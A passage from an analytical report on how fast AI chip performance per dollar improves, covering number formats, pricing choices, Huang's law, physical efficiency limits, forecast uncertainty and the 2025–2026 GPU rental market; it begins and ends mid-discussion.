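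The 2026 figure of 1.7 years is below that limit, but it does not show that the long-run trend has sped up. Epoch AI's overview *What you need to know about AI chips* (November 2026) still gives a doubling time of about 2.5 years across chip generations since the early 2010s, and puts Blackwell on the same trend. That figure compares chip generations, whereas the 49% also reflects how quickly spending moves to a new generation, which happens over the year or so after it goes on sale. The 49% comes from a short window that includes one such move.

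| Estimate | Chips and period | Growth in performance per dollar, per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Average dollar spent, 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 16-bit | Nvidia datacentre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 41% | 2.0 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 32-bit | Nvidia datacentre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 31% | 2.5 years |
| Epoch AI, 2022, machine learning | 26 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 40% | 2.1 years |
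| Epoch AI, 2022, all | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 33% | 2.5 years |
| Epoch AI, 2022, top | 57 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 26% | 3.0 years |

### How the number format changes the answer

The choice of number format can affect the estimated trend more than the choice of chips. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026), a study of whether to store AI-generated content or regenerate it each time, fits two trends to the datacentre GPUs in Epoch AI's hardware database. The cost of computing falls 30% a year when every chip is rated at 16 bits, and 41% a year when each is rated in the shortest format it supports.

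These are falls in cost, which are easy to confuse with growth in performance per dollar. If the cost of an operation falls 30%, a dollar buys 1/0.70 = 1.43 times as many operations, so performance per dollar grows 43%. A 41% fall means growth of 69%. For the same chips at the same prices, performance per dollar therefore doubles every 1.9 years or every 1.3 years, depending only on the format.

The 69% figure is meaningful for developers who can use 4-bit numbers, because they benefit from the faster speed. But that saving depends on their software tolerating less precise numbers, not just on the chip, and number formats can't keep getting shorter for much longer.

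Even careful sources sometimes compare chips using different number formats. According to Epoch AI, the H100 of 2022 cost six times as much as the P100 of 2016 but did 17 times as much computation per dollar. That implies a doubling every 1.5 years, much faster than the 2.5-year doubling time given on the same page. Together, the two ratios imply that the H100 is about 100 times as fast (6 × 17), which matches its 8-bit speed divided by the P100's 16-bit speed. At 16 bits for both chips, the gain per dollar would be about half as large and the doubling time would be 1.9 years.

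Multiplying speed by the number of bits removes most of this problem, but the adjustment is exact only if a chip runs twice as fast when the numbers are half as long. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, Nvidia's B300, a close relative of the GB300, does 4,500 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and 14,000 trillion at 4 bits. So it scores 36,000 trillion bit-operations a second at 8 bits but 56,000 trillion at 4 bits. The P100, at 19 trillion 16-bit operations a second, scores about 300 trillion.

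The GB300's roughly 200-fold advantage over the P100 fits its 4-bit score, which is 184 times the P100's, but its 8-bit score is only 118 times as high. At 8 bits, the gain per dollar since 2016 would be about 22-fold instead of 37-fold, and the doubling time would be 2.0 years. This correction also affects the headline estimate, because the GB300 accounted for more than half of all spending at the end of 2025. Reducing its performance by the same ratio in Epoch AI's sales data lowers the fitted growth rate from 49% to about 40% a year. The 40% figure is probably more useful for someone who trains models in 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic.

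Other studies err in the opposite direction because they leave out the hardware that AI uses most. Economists led by Martin Baily found that the cost of computing on GPUs fell about 24% a year, which means performance per dollar rose about 32% a year. They used 32-bit speeds from a database that includes laptop and gaming chips and mostly omits Tensor Cores. The 32-bit chart from Our World in Data also leaves out the speed that modern chips gain from shorter number formats.

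### Which chips to count

An analyst can calculate average performance per dollar by giving every chip model equal weight or by weighting each model by how much people spend on it. Epoch AI lists six chips or groups of chips on sale at the end of 2024 and six at the end of 2025. Over that year, the average rose 21% with equal weights and 80% with spending weights. The spending-weighted average rose more because buyers quickly shifted spending from the H100 to Blackwell.

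Spending weights are better for estimating how much computing the industry gets for its money. They are less suitable for judging how fast engineers are improving chips, because they also reflect changes in what people buy, a problem Epoch AI identified in 2022 with its data on machine-learning GPUs. The weights are also estimates, because chip companies rarely publish unit sales. Epoch AI infers those sales from revenue and from assumptions about the mix of products, and acknowledges that these assumptions are uncertain.

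Equal weighting also has a drawback, because a chip that hardly anyone bought counts as much as the H100. This is Del Sozzo and colleagues' main complaint about Epoch AI's earlier hardware trends, which covered about 170 devices. They also object that Epoch AI analysed Tensor Cores separately from a chip's ordinary arithmetic units, although both share the chip's limited space. The two approaches put growth in 16-bit speed at 62% and 36% a year. Per dollar, the estimates are closer, at 41% and 30% for 16-bit and 31% and 30% for 32-bit. The 32-bit trend per dollar is therefore more robust than the dispute over raw speed suggests.

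### Which price to use

The price given for a single chip can vary between studies. The H100 costs $34,000 in Epoch AI's figures for release prices, but $30,000 for 2023 and $26,000 for 2025 in its sales analysis. In another calculation, Epoch AI divides the price of a complete eight-GPU Nvidia server by eight, so the price per chip includes the cost of the server and the connections between chips. Where Nvidia has published no price, Epoch AI relies on news coverage and archives of hardware prices, or on reported orders and remarks by executives.

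Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the B300 gives 5.2 times as much performance per dollar as the H20. Epoch AI's figures put the closely related GB300 at 7.3 times the H20. The chips' speeds are public and differ little between the two studies, so most of the gap comes from the prices they use.

Google's and Amazon's chips are also hard to price, because until recently neither company sold them. Epoch AI values them at what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, whereas Nvidia's prices include a large profit margin. By this measure, Google's TPU v6e gives 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 and 2.5 times as much as a GB300. An outside customer could not have bought a TPU v6e at that price, but Google does pay it, so a forecaster estimating what Google can afford to train should use that price.

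So far this has had a modest effect on the average because most of the spending went to Nvidia, but the effect could grow. Broadcom, a chip company, shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If Google's share of spending keeps rising and Epoch AI keeps valuing Google's chips at cost, average performance per dollar will go up even if chips don't improve.

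How analysts adjust for inflation also depends on their purpose. Our World in Data uses the US Consumer Price Index because it reflects what else people could have bought with the money. Epoch AI uses a producer price index for the data industry in its comparison of servers. The choice of index rarely changes the trend by more than a few percentage points a year, far less than a change of number format can.

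These are all purchase prices for chips. They leave out electricity, cooling and buildings, and they can't be used to estimate the running costs that Our World in Data also excludes or rental prices, which have followed a different path. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* attributes 60% of the cost of owning and running a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre to servers, so even a large fall in chip prices would leave a good part of that cost unchanged.

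### Peak speed and the memory problem

Every estimate so far uses peak speed, the most operations a chip could do in a second if nothing delayed it. The official rating also assumes a "boost" clock speed that the chip can sustain only for a limited time before it gets too hot. Analysts use peak speed because it is available for every chip, whereas no benchmark covers both a GPU from 2007 and one from 2025.

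The main thing that slows a chip down is fetching numbers from memory. A chip has to fetch numbers before it can multiply them, and most are stored in separate memory chips beside the processor. Nvidia's first datacentre GPU, the C870 of 2007, could fetch about 19 billion 32-bit numbers and do about 350 billion operations a second, so it had to use each number 18 times to run at full speed. The B300 can fetch 3.85 trillion 16-bit numbers and do 2,250 trillion operations a second, so it has to use each one about 580 times. Training reuses numbers fairly well, because it multiplies very large grids of numbers in which each number takes part in many calculations. Generating text one small piece at a time reuses them much less, so the arithmetic units can be idle for much of the time.

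In Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, a dollar buys only 8 to 9% more memory capacity or bandwidth each year. If memory bandwidth were the only limit on a task, performance per dollar would double about every nine years instead of every two. Epoch AI's earlier *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that memory bandwidth lagged, doubling about every four years per chip. Memory's share of AI chip component costs also rose, from 52% in early 2024 to 63% by May 2026, according to Epoch AI.

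Recent evidence suggests that peak speed can also understate progress, at least for one kind of work. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity had grown only 2.6-fold. The calculation uses a new index that accounts for memory and communication between chips, both of which evidently improved faster than arithmetic in newer systems. Peak speed per dollar is therefore a reasonable guide to the cost of training, where chips mostly do large multiplications, but a poor guide to the cost of running a finished model.

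### Why Huang's law overstates the trend

Huang's law is the claim that GPUs improve much faster than Moore's law would suggest. It is named after Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who originally claimed a 25-fold improvement every five years, or a doubling every 1.1 years. In 2022 Epoch AI compared this rate with its data on 470 GPUs and found that it greatly overstated their progress. In 2024 Huang claimed a faster rate, saying that AI computing had improved a thousandfold in eight years, which is growth of 138% a year, or a doubling every ten months.

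The thousandfold figure compares the P100 of 2016, at 19 trillion operations a second, with the B200 of 2024, at 20,000 trillion. Both numbers are correct, but the P100's is for 16-bit arithmetic and the B200's is for 4-bit. The B200's figure also assumes sparsity, a feature that lets the chip skip work when at least two of every four numbers are zero. Sparsity doubles the rated speed, but many programs can't use it.

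The table removes these advantages one at a time. It assumes that halving the number of bits doubles the speed, and uses prices of $5,700 for the P100 and $40,000 for the B200.

| Comparison of the P100 with the B200 | Gain over eight years | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Huang presented it | 1,050-fold | 138% | 0.8 years |
| Without sparsity | 530-fold | 119% | 0.9 years |
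| With 16-bit arithmetic on both chips | 130-fold | 84% | 1.1 years |
| Per dollar | 19-fold | 44% | 1.9 years |

The remaining improvement is 44% a year in ordinary dollars, close to the 41% that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for 16-bit arithmetic across Nvidia's whole range. Even 44% slightly overstates the usual pace, because the comparison starts with the P100, the last of its line before Tensor Cores, and so includes a large one-off gain. Huang's version also uses only five chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues add that mixing formats is especially misleading for forecasts, since nobody can keep halving the number of bits.

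Nvidia's more recent claims are larger. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar 2026), an article on the company's blog, reports that Nvidia's new Vera Rubin system produces AI output at a thirty-fifth of the cost of a GB300 system. At 49% a year, a 35-fold gain in performance per dollar would take about nine years. But the claim concerns complete systems running AI agents on long coding tasks, where memory, networking and software matter at least as much as arithmetic. It may well be accurate for that exact workload, but it doesn't show how much more training computation a dollar will buy.

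## What drives the improvement and how far it can be extrapolated

Chip designers have several ways to make a dollar buy more computing, and some of them work only once. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, has twice broken the company's gains into factors. Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, explained a thousandfold rise in the speed of a single GPU over ten years. Dally (2026), in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, explained a 5,000-fold rise over twelve years, from the Kepler chips of 2012 to Blackwell. The factors in each column multiply to the total.

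| Source of the gain | Ten years, 1,000-fold | Twelve years, 5,000-fold | Room for more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 | 32 | Two more halvings at most |
| Instructions for matrix arithmetic | 12.5 | about 13 | Very little |
| Smaller transistors | 2.5 | 3 | Some, slowly |
| Skipping zeros (sparsity) | 2 | 2 | Some, for programs that can use it |
| Two pieces of silicon per chip | n/a | 2 | Yes, but each piece costs money |

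Dally gave no figure for matrix instructions in the later talk, so the 13 is what remains after dividing 5,000 by the other factors.

### Gains from chip design

A chip uses energy to fetch and decode each instruction as well as to do the arithmetic. Dally puts this overhead at about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per instruction, compared with 1.5 for a single multiply-and-add. A chip that does one multiply-and-add per instruction therefore spends 95% of its energy on overhead. The first Tensor Cores did 64 multiplications and 64 additions with one instruction, which cut the share to about 21%, and in current GPUs it is about 11%. Most of the gain from this source has already happened, since removing the remaining overhead would allow only about 12% more arithmetic for the same energy.

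Larger chips hold more arithmetic units, but the equipment that prints circuits can cover only a limited area at a time, and the H100 is already close to that limit. Nvidia got round it in Blackwell by joining two dies, or pieces of silicon, to work as one chip, and it could join more. But the buyer pays for every die, so a second one doubles the chip's speed without necessarily improving its speed per dollar. Smaller dies may save some money because, as Del Sozzo and colleagues point out, a manufacturing defect then ruins less silicon. Power use has also risen, from 171 watts for Nvidia's first datacentre GPU to 1,100 watts for the B300.

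Smaller transistors and the second die together account for a sixfold gain in twelve years, or 16% a year. The prices of Nvidia's top chips rose faster than that, so these two sources alone would not have made computing cheaper. This comparison somewhat understates the manufacturers' contribution, since Nvidia could raise its prices partly because its designers had made the chips so much better.

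### From 32 bits to 4

Shorter numbers take much less work to multiply. Multiplying two four-digit numbers by hand takes 16 small products, one for each pair of digits, while multiplying two two-digit numbers takes four. The work scales the same way with bits. On the older manufacturing process for which Dally gives figures, multiplying 32-bit whole numbers takes 3.1 picojoules and multiplying 8-bit ones takes 0.2. The energy needed to move a number across the chip falls only in proportion to the number's length.

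Halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's rated speed, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. Going from 32 bits to 16, 8 and then 4 should therefore increase the rated speed eightfold. Dally's factor of 32 is larger because he counts the energy saved in multiplication. His figure is rough, because the savings he lists for the three steps (fourfold, fourfold and almost fourfold) multiply to nearly 64.

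An eightfold change over twelve years averages 19% a year. In *To Store or To Regenerate?*, performance per dollar grew 43% a year at 16 bits and 69% a year in each chip's shortest format, which implies that shorter formats added about 18% a year (1.69 / 1.43). The two estimates agree well.

The length of a number can be halved only twice more, from 4 bits to 2 and then to 1. A 4-bit number can take 16 values, a 2-bit number four and a 1-bit number two. Even if AI models worked perfectly with 1-bit numbers, the remaining gain would be about fourfold. At the past pace of one halving every four years, that gain would run out by 2032, and growth would drop from 69% a year to 43%. Epoch AI's figure of 49% would change much less, because its measure multiplies speed by the number of bits.

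Dally was more hopeful in his 2026 talk, where he said that chips can go well below four bits and that some coding methods use less than one bit per symbol on average. He expected several more doublings but thought they would be harder than the early ones. These coding methods would probably help more with storing and moving numbers than with multiplying them, since a chip normally has to decode a number before calculating with it.

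Nvidia has already worked hard to make four bits usable. Its format gives every 16 numbers a shared 8-bit scale, so each number takes 4.5 bits on average, and it cuts off extreme values to represent the common ones more precisely. Dally says the result is almost as accurate as six bits. These methods let developers use the speed of a 4-bit chip, but they don't halve the number of bits again.

### Why smaller transistors help less than they did

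For decades, smaller transistors were cheaper and faster and used less power. The IBM scientist Robert Dennard co-wrote a 1974 paper that explained why. If engineers shrink every dimension of a circuit to 0.7 of its former size and lower the voltage by the same proportion, twice as many transistors fit in the same area, and each can switch about 1.4 times as fast. The energy per switch is proportional to capacitance (the charge a part stores per volt) times the square of the voltage, so it falls to 0.7³, or about a third, of its former value. Each transistor then uses half as much power, so the chip gives off no more heat than before, even with twice as many transistors.

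This pattern, called Dennard scaling, broke down in the mid-2000s because engineers could not keep lowering the voltage. At low voltages transistors do not switch off completely, so they leak current. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, cite estimates that leakage grew from 0.01% of the power used for switching to roughly 10% as circuit features shrank from 1,000 nanometres to 100. With the voltage fixed, the same shrink leaves each transistor's power unchanged, so a chip with twice as many transistors in the same area gives off twice as much heat.

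Designers responded by limiting clock speeds and adding units that work in parallel, which suited GPUs. Later transistor designs greatly reduced leakage, but efficiency never again improved at its old pace. The studies that Ho and colleagues cite found that arithmetic per joule doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 and every 2.7 years afterwards.

The cost of a transistor is the price of a finished wafer, the silicon disc on which manufacturers print chips, divided by the number of working transistors on it. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) reports that this cost fell 39% a year over 38 years of data. It has fallen more slowly on recent processes, because they need more steps and more expensive machines. If a new process doubles the number of transistors on a wafer but raises its price by 60%, the cost per transistor falls 20% instead of 50%. Manufacturers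 don't publish wafer prices, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain.

The shrinking itself has also slowed, by more than the names of the processes suggest. According to Dally, the spacing of the metal wires fell by slightly less than a factor of three between the "28-nanometre" and "4-nanometre" processes, whose names imply a sevenfold reduction. The 2022 industry roadmap, which Ho and colleagues use, projects that the spacing of transistor gates will fall only from 48 nanometres to 38 by 2037. If both dimensions shrank in that proportion, about 1.6 times as many transistors would fit in the same area, which is less than one doubling in fifteen years. Manufacturers could add more by stacking transistors.

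### More researchers for the same progress

Moore's law has also needed a growing research effort. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb (2020) found that doubling the number of transistors per chip every two years took about 18 times as many researchers by the mid-2010s as in the early 1970s. Research effort therefore had to grow about 7% a year to keep progress steady, and each doubling needed roughly 14% more researchers than the one before.

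If the number of researchers stopped growing, progress would slow but not stop. If twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, a fixed workforce would take about 14% longer for each doubling than for the one before, and five doublings would take about 14 years instead of ten. After 15 years, progress would be half as fast as at the start.

These estimates are for transistor counts, but much of the recent gain in AI chips came from design, which needed fewer people. NVIDIA's *Heeding Huang's Law* says a research team of just over 300 helped deliver the thousandfold gain. Dally estimates that designing a whole new GPU takes about 3,000 person-years. But as the gains from matrix instructions and shorter number formats run out, progress will depend more on manufacturing, where the amount of research needed has grown for decades.

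AI could supply the extra effort. If AI systems did all the research on a fixed budget, each doubling of price-performance would double the number of systems at work, but the next doubling would need only 14% more research effort. Progress would then accelerate until something other than research effort limited it, possibly construction time. A semiconductor plant takes about 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production, according to a study cited in Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and economic growth. New manufacturing processes also need physical trials, which take time however many researchers are available. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, doubt that AI will speed up hardware quickly, because energy efficiency is already running into limits set by well-understood laws of semiconductor physics.

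### Two rules for extending a trend

The simplest way to extrapolate is to assume that cost keeps falling at a constant rate over time:

cost after t years = cost today × e^(μt),

where μ is negative if the technology is improving. Wright's law, named after an aircraft engineer who proposed it in 1936, uses production instead of time:

cost = a × (cumulative production)^(−b).

Under this rule, cost falls by the same percentage every time the total number ever made doubles.

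Wright's law and the constant-rate rule give the same forecast as long as cumulative production grows at a steady rate, but their forecasts differ when that rate changes. As a rough illustration, we can use the world's total AI computing capacity as a stand-in for cumulative production. Epoch AI found that this capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, which is about 1.4 doublings. If performance per dollar grows 49% a year, the cost of computing falls 33% a year, or 25% for each doubling of cumulative production. If spending on chips then slowed and cumulative production took two years to double, Wright's law would predict growth in performance per dollar of only 16% a year, while the constant-rate rule would still predict 49%.

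Past data do little to show which rule is better. Farmer and Lafond report that an earlier study, on almost the same set of technologies, found the two roughly tied for first place in forecasting tests. We would expect a tie if production mostly grew at steady rates. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because cheaper chips sell in larger numbers. A forecaster who expects a boom or a crash in AI investment should probably try both rules, but if growth is steady, the constant rate needs less data.

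### How wrong a ten-year forecast can be

Farmer and Lafond also worked out how far off a constant-rate forecast is likely to be. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t).

Here y is the natural logarithm of cost, μ is the average yearly change and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. Each shock permanently shifts the expected path of costs. If a shortage makes chips 20% more expensive this year, the forecast for every later year also rises by 20%.

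A forecaster estimates μ from m years of data and projects it τ years ahead. The variance of the error in the logarithm is

K² × (τ + τ²/m).

The first term, τ, comes from new shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The second, τ²/m, comes from misjudging the trend. It grows with the square of the horizon because an error in the yearly rate adds up each year, and it shrinks as the forecaster gets more data.

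For AI chips, a reasonable value of K is 0.3, which means that a typical year's change misses the trend by about 30%. Farmer and Lafond found 0.24 for transistors and 0.38 for computer memory. They also found that costs are noisier for technologies that improve faster. Their fitted line gives a K of 0.28 for growth of 41% a year and 0.32 for 49%.

Del Sozzo and colleagues measured an improvement of 41% a year for 16-bit arithmetic over 18 years, which would give a 31-fold gain if it continued for another ten. In natural logarithms, the variance of this forecast is 0.09 × (10 + 100/18) = 1.40 and the standard deviation is 1.18. A 90% band extends 1.645 standard deviations, or 1.95, either side of the forecast, which is a factor of 7 in each direction.

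| Trend used | Central forecast for ten years | 90% band |
|---|---|---|
| 41% a year, from 18 years of data | 31-fold | 4.4-fold to 218-fold |
| 49% a year, from 3 years of data | 54-fold | 2.1-fold to 1,390-fold |

The ends of the upper band correspond to doubling times of 4.7 and 1.3 years. The lower band is far wider because it is based on only three years of data. It would be wider still if the value of K were not taken from other technologies. When a forecaster estimates K from the same data, Farmer and Lafond multiply the expected squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which has no finite value when m is 3.

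Even the upper band is probably too narrow. The formula assumes that each year's shock is independent of the last, but in the transistor data bad years tended to follow bad years. Allowing for that correlation widens the band to 3.3-fold to 291-fold. Farmer and Lafond also tested their method only on technologies that had improved. They began with 66 and dropped 13 whose improvement was not statistically significant, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive.

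Extending past trends in computing would sometimes have produced errors larger than the formula's 90% band. With K at 0.3, the band for a 20-year forecast from ten years of data is a factor of 46 either way, but extending the 1975–1985 trend to 2005 would have given a figure almost 10,000 times too low. For a 17-year forecast from five years of data, the band is a factor of 71, but extending the 2000–2005 trend for CPUs to 2022 would have given a figure about 200 times too high. 1985 and 2005 were two of the worst times to make a forecast, so these errors are larger than usual. But both forecasts would have failed because the trend changed, and a model with a single μ doesn't allow for that.

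### Physical ceilings

Physics limits how far these trends can go, though the exact limits are unknown. Ho and colleagues estimated the least energy that a conventional chip could use for one 4-bit operation, including the energy to switch transistors and to charge the wires between them. Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, and a transistor probably needs ten to a hundred times that minimum to work reliably. They assumed that an operation switches between 30 and 3,000 transistors, gave similar ranges for the other quantities, and calculated the energy use for many random combinations of values.

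Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. After adjusting for number format, this is about 207 times as efficient as an H100, or 7.7 doublings. The remaining gain ranges from 40-fold to 1,000-fold within one standard deviation of that estimate. Recent progress towards the limit has been slow at 16 bits. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues' figures, the B300 of 2025 does only about 45% more 16-bit arithmetic per joule than the H100 of 2022, because Nvidia put much of its effort into 4-bit speed.

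As long as electricity is not free, a limit on energy efficiency also limits how far the cost of computing can fall. Ho and colleagues calculate that a $30,000 H100 uses about $3,000 of electricity in five years, at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. A chip 207 times as efficient would still need $14.50 of electricity to do the same work. So even if chips cost nothing, the total could fall only from $33,000 to $14.50, a factor of about 2,300.

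*GATE* has a much higher ceiling, but it applies only to the purchase price of hardware. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, or 3 × 10²² a year. At its mid-2023 price of about $30,000, that is about 10¹⁸ FLOP per year per dollar. The ceiling in *GATE* is 10²³ FLOP per year per dollar, 100,000 times higher. The table counts the doublings left from mid-2023.

| Ceiling | Gain left over an H100 | Doublings left | Date if each takes 1.7 years | Date if each takes 2.5 years |
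|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy efficiency, central estimate | 207-fold | 7.7 | 2036 | 2042 |
| Chip plus electricity, at 2023 power prices | 2,300-fold | 11.2 | 2042 | 2051 |
| Hardware price alone, *GATE* | 100,000-fold | 16.6 | 2051 | 2065 |

Electricity would therefore stop the fall in total cost 9 to 14 years before hardware prices reached the ceiling in *GATE*. Cheaper electricity would postpone that date, but each later doubling of price-performance would require the price of electricity to halve.

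Progress would probably slow down well before it reached any of these limits. In *GATE*, the growth rate is multiplied by the share of the remaining distance, measured in doublings:

(log ceiling − log current level) / (log ceiling − log starting level).

Halfway to the ceiling, hardware improves at half the rate it otherwise would. With an initial doubling time of 1.7 years and no change in research effort or productivity, the first 8.3 doublings would take about 20 years instead of 14, and hardware would approach the ceiling without ever reaching it. The formula is a convenient assumption, since there is no evidence yet about how progress slows near such a limit.

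Some forecasters who sound pessimistic about hardware expect it to improve at much the same pace as the trend. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote in 2023 that hardware would improve by no more than about 100-fold in 15 years. That is at most about 36% a year, or a doubling every 2.3 years, which is within the range of the measured trends. Their doubts about early transformative AI come more from how much computing they think it needs. They estimate that current hardware is about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the human brain.

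A different kind of chip could raise the ceiling on energy efficiency. Present circuits turn the energy stored in a transistor or wire into heat almost every time it switches. Reversible circuits would recover much of that energy. They are possible in principle, but engineers would have to redesign the circuits substantially. Ho and colleagues exclude reversible, optical and analogue computing from their estimate, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders see no real successor to the transistor.

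## Why computing can cost more to rent while chips improve

A dollar spent buying AI chips has recently bought about 49% more computing each year, but a dollar spent renting them has sometimes bought less than before. The price of renting an H100 chip on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The leading AI laboratories rent much of their computing, so a forecast based on purchase prices can be wrong about how much they can afford.

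### Three prices for one chip

The cost of making a chip covers silicon, memory and assembly. The purchase price adds the designer's profit. The hourly rent goes to a cloud company, which has to pay for the chip, interest, electricity, a building and staff.

An H100 server with eight GPUs costs $250,000 to $320,000, according to *Blackwell & Vera Rubin GPU Price Increase 2027* (Narahari, 2026), a guide from the rental marketplace Akash. At $280,000, each GPU costs $35,000. A cloud company that borrows this at 7% and repays it over five years pays about $8,500 a year, or $0.97 an hour. If servers make up 60% of all costs, as Epoch AI estimates for a typical large AI data centre, the full cost is about $1.60 an hour. At 15% interest, it would be about $1.85. Both rates are realistic, since *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) describes two companies that pay them to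 finance the same Nvidia chips.

These costs do not determine the rent. Once a company owns a chip, it gains by renting it out for anything above its running costs, and an H100 uses only about seven cents' worth of electricity an hour, so rents can fall well below $1.60 in a glut. In a shortage, the owner can charge whatever the most eager customers will pay, because new supply takes a year or more to arrive. In spring 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis found that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

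Rents also depend on how long the customer commits. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared what data centre companies earn per megawatt of capacity.

| Commitment | Revenue per megawatt, per year |
|---|---|
| Three to six months | about $40 million |
| Three years | over $20 million |
| Five years | $9.7 million to $18.7 million |
| *Construction cost, spread over five years* | *$8.6 million to $11.4 million* |

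Five-year rents are between one and two times the construction cost, while short-term rents are about four times as high. Competitors have time to build more capacity during a five-year contract, which probably explains why its price stays closer to cost.

### From falling rents to a shortage

After an earlier shortage, the average H100 rent fell from $6.62 an hour in late 2023 to $2.80 in November 2025, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. Small cloud companies drove prices down, while Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle kept theirs largely unchanged, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by TrendForce. Most observers expected H100 rents to keep falling as Blackwell chips, which compute more cheaply, became available.

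The price of renting GPUs on one-year contracts rose 38% in five months. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes this mainly to demand from AI agents, image and video generators, and openly available models. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the same rate they had agreed to two or three years earlier. Others sublet parts of their clusters.

Rising memory prices made the shortage worse. By early 2026, some kinds of computer memory cost four or five times as much as a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than their own costs had risen, so some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new data centres. This kept new chips off the rental market and pushed up rents for chips already installed.

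Rental prices for newer chips then rose too. The B200, a Blackwell chip, reached a record $6.11 an hour on 30 May, according to data from the rental platform Ornn in TechNews' *輝達 B200 租賃報價回落 Kalshi 交易員：難回前高* (2026). The price then slipped, and traders on the prediction market Kalshi doubted that it would return to that level. By early September it was $6.38, and it kept rising until early November.

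In August, Bloomberg reported that Nvidia had told large customers to expect price increases of more than 15% on many servers shipping in early 2027. The Information put the figure at around 17%. Narahari summarises both reports, which attributed the increases to memory. The new systems also contain more of it. Morgan Stanley estimates that memory accounts for $374,000 of a $3.99 million GB300 rack and $2 million of a $7.8 million Vera Rubin rack. The Vera Rubin rack has to be almost twice as fast as the GB300 rack to match its performance per dollar.

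A 17% increase in hardware prices cancels about five months of progress at 49% a year. If hardware makes up 60% of a cloud company's costs, passing on the increase adds only about 10% to the hourly rate.

### The market eases in November

In November 2026 The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden oversupply of chips. Rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen 30 to 40% within weeks, according to a summary in 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026). New US rules had stopped Chinese companies from using advanced chips through data centres in Southeast Asia, which freed chips for American customers. Demand had also weakened because borrowing had become more expensive and data centres were slow to open.

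SpaceX, which rents chips to Anthropic and Google, cut its price for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, an older chip. SpaceX offered them to others at about $5, which is 23% below the market rate according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Elon Musk confirmed the Blackwell cut but said prices for the large clusters used in training were still rising.

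Hourly rents fell much less than multi-year ones. Ornn's on-demand price for the B200 dropped 8.8% between 8 and 24 November, which Ornn's head of markets called a one-off. The companies that publish rental indexes saw no sign of weaker demand, according to Сизов's *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (2026). In the week to 28 November, the B200's price rose 4.7%, while the newer B300's fell 5.7% (EconoTimes, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*, 2026).

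These reports are compatible because a three-year rent roughly reflects what the chip's owner and renter expect it to earn over three years, so that rent can fall sharply while today's rent hardly moves. In April, by contrast, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that some customers were paying more than the on-demand price to secure chips for later. Owners and renters seem to have gone from expecting a worse shortage to expecting it to ease. However, there is little evidence for the size of the fall. The only individual buyer quoted, the head of Featherless AI, had signed contracts of three to five years at 20% below October's average.

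### How far the indexes disagree

Different indexes give very different rents for the same chip.

| Chip and date | Lower figure | Higher figure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, mid-October 2026 | $2.74 (completed rentals) | $3.53 (advertised prices) | 29% |
| B200, early September 2026 | $5.52 (SemiAnalysis) | $6.38 (Ornn) | 16% |
| B200, early December 2026 | $6.62 (SemiAnalysis) | $8.92 (Ornn) | 35% |

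The H100 figures come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), which warns that they are based on different kinds of data and cover slightly different days. For the B200, the indexes differ on how much the rent rose as well as on its level. Over the same three months, it rose 20% by SemiAnalysis's measure and 40% by Ornn's.

An index can also fail to reflect a shortage. SemiAnalysis's composite index for the H100 stayed at about $2.80 from November 2025 to March 2026, while the price of one-year contracts rose by more than a third. The composite gives extra weight to the largest cloud companies, which seldom change their prices. And when demand surges in the on-demand market, chips mostly sell out rather than rise in price. By February no H100s were available on demand at any listed price, so the index was tracking a price at which customers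 could not rent them.

Most rental business is done under contracts of six months or more, at privately negotiated prices. Contract prices are therefore a better guide for forecasts about large training runs, even though they are harder to obtain and the data come partly from surveys.

### What a rent rise does to computing per dollar

At its peak 16-bit speed, an H100 does about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour. Dividing by the hourly rent gives the computing that a rental dollar buys:

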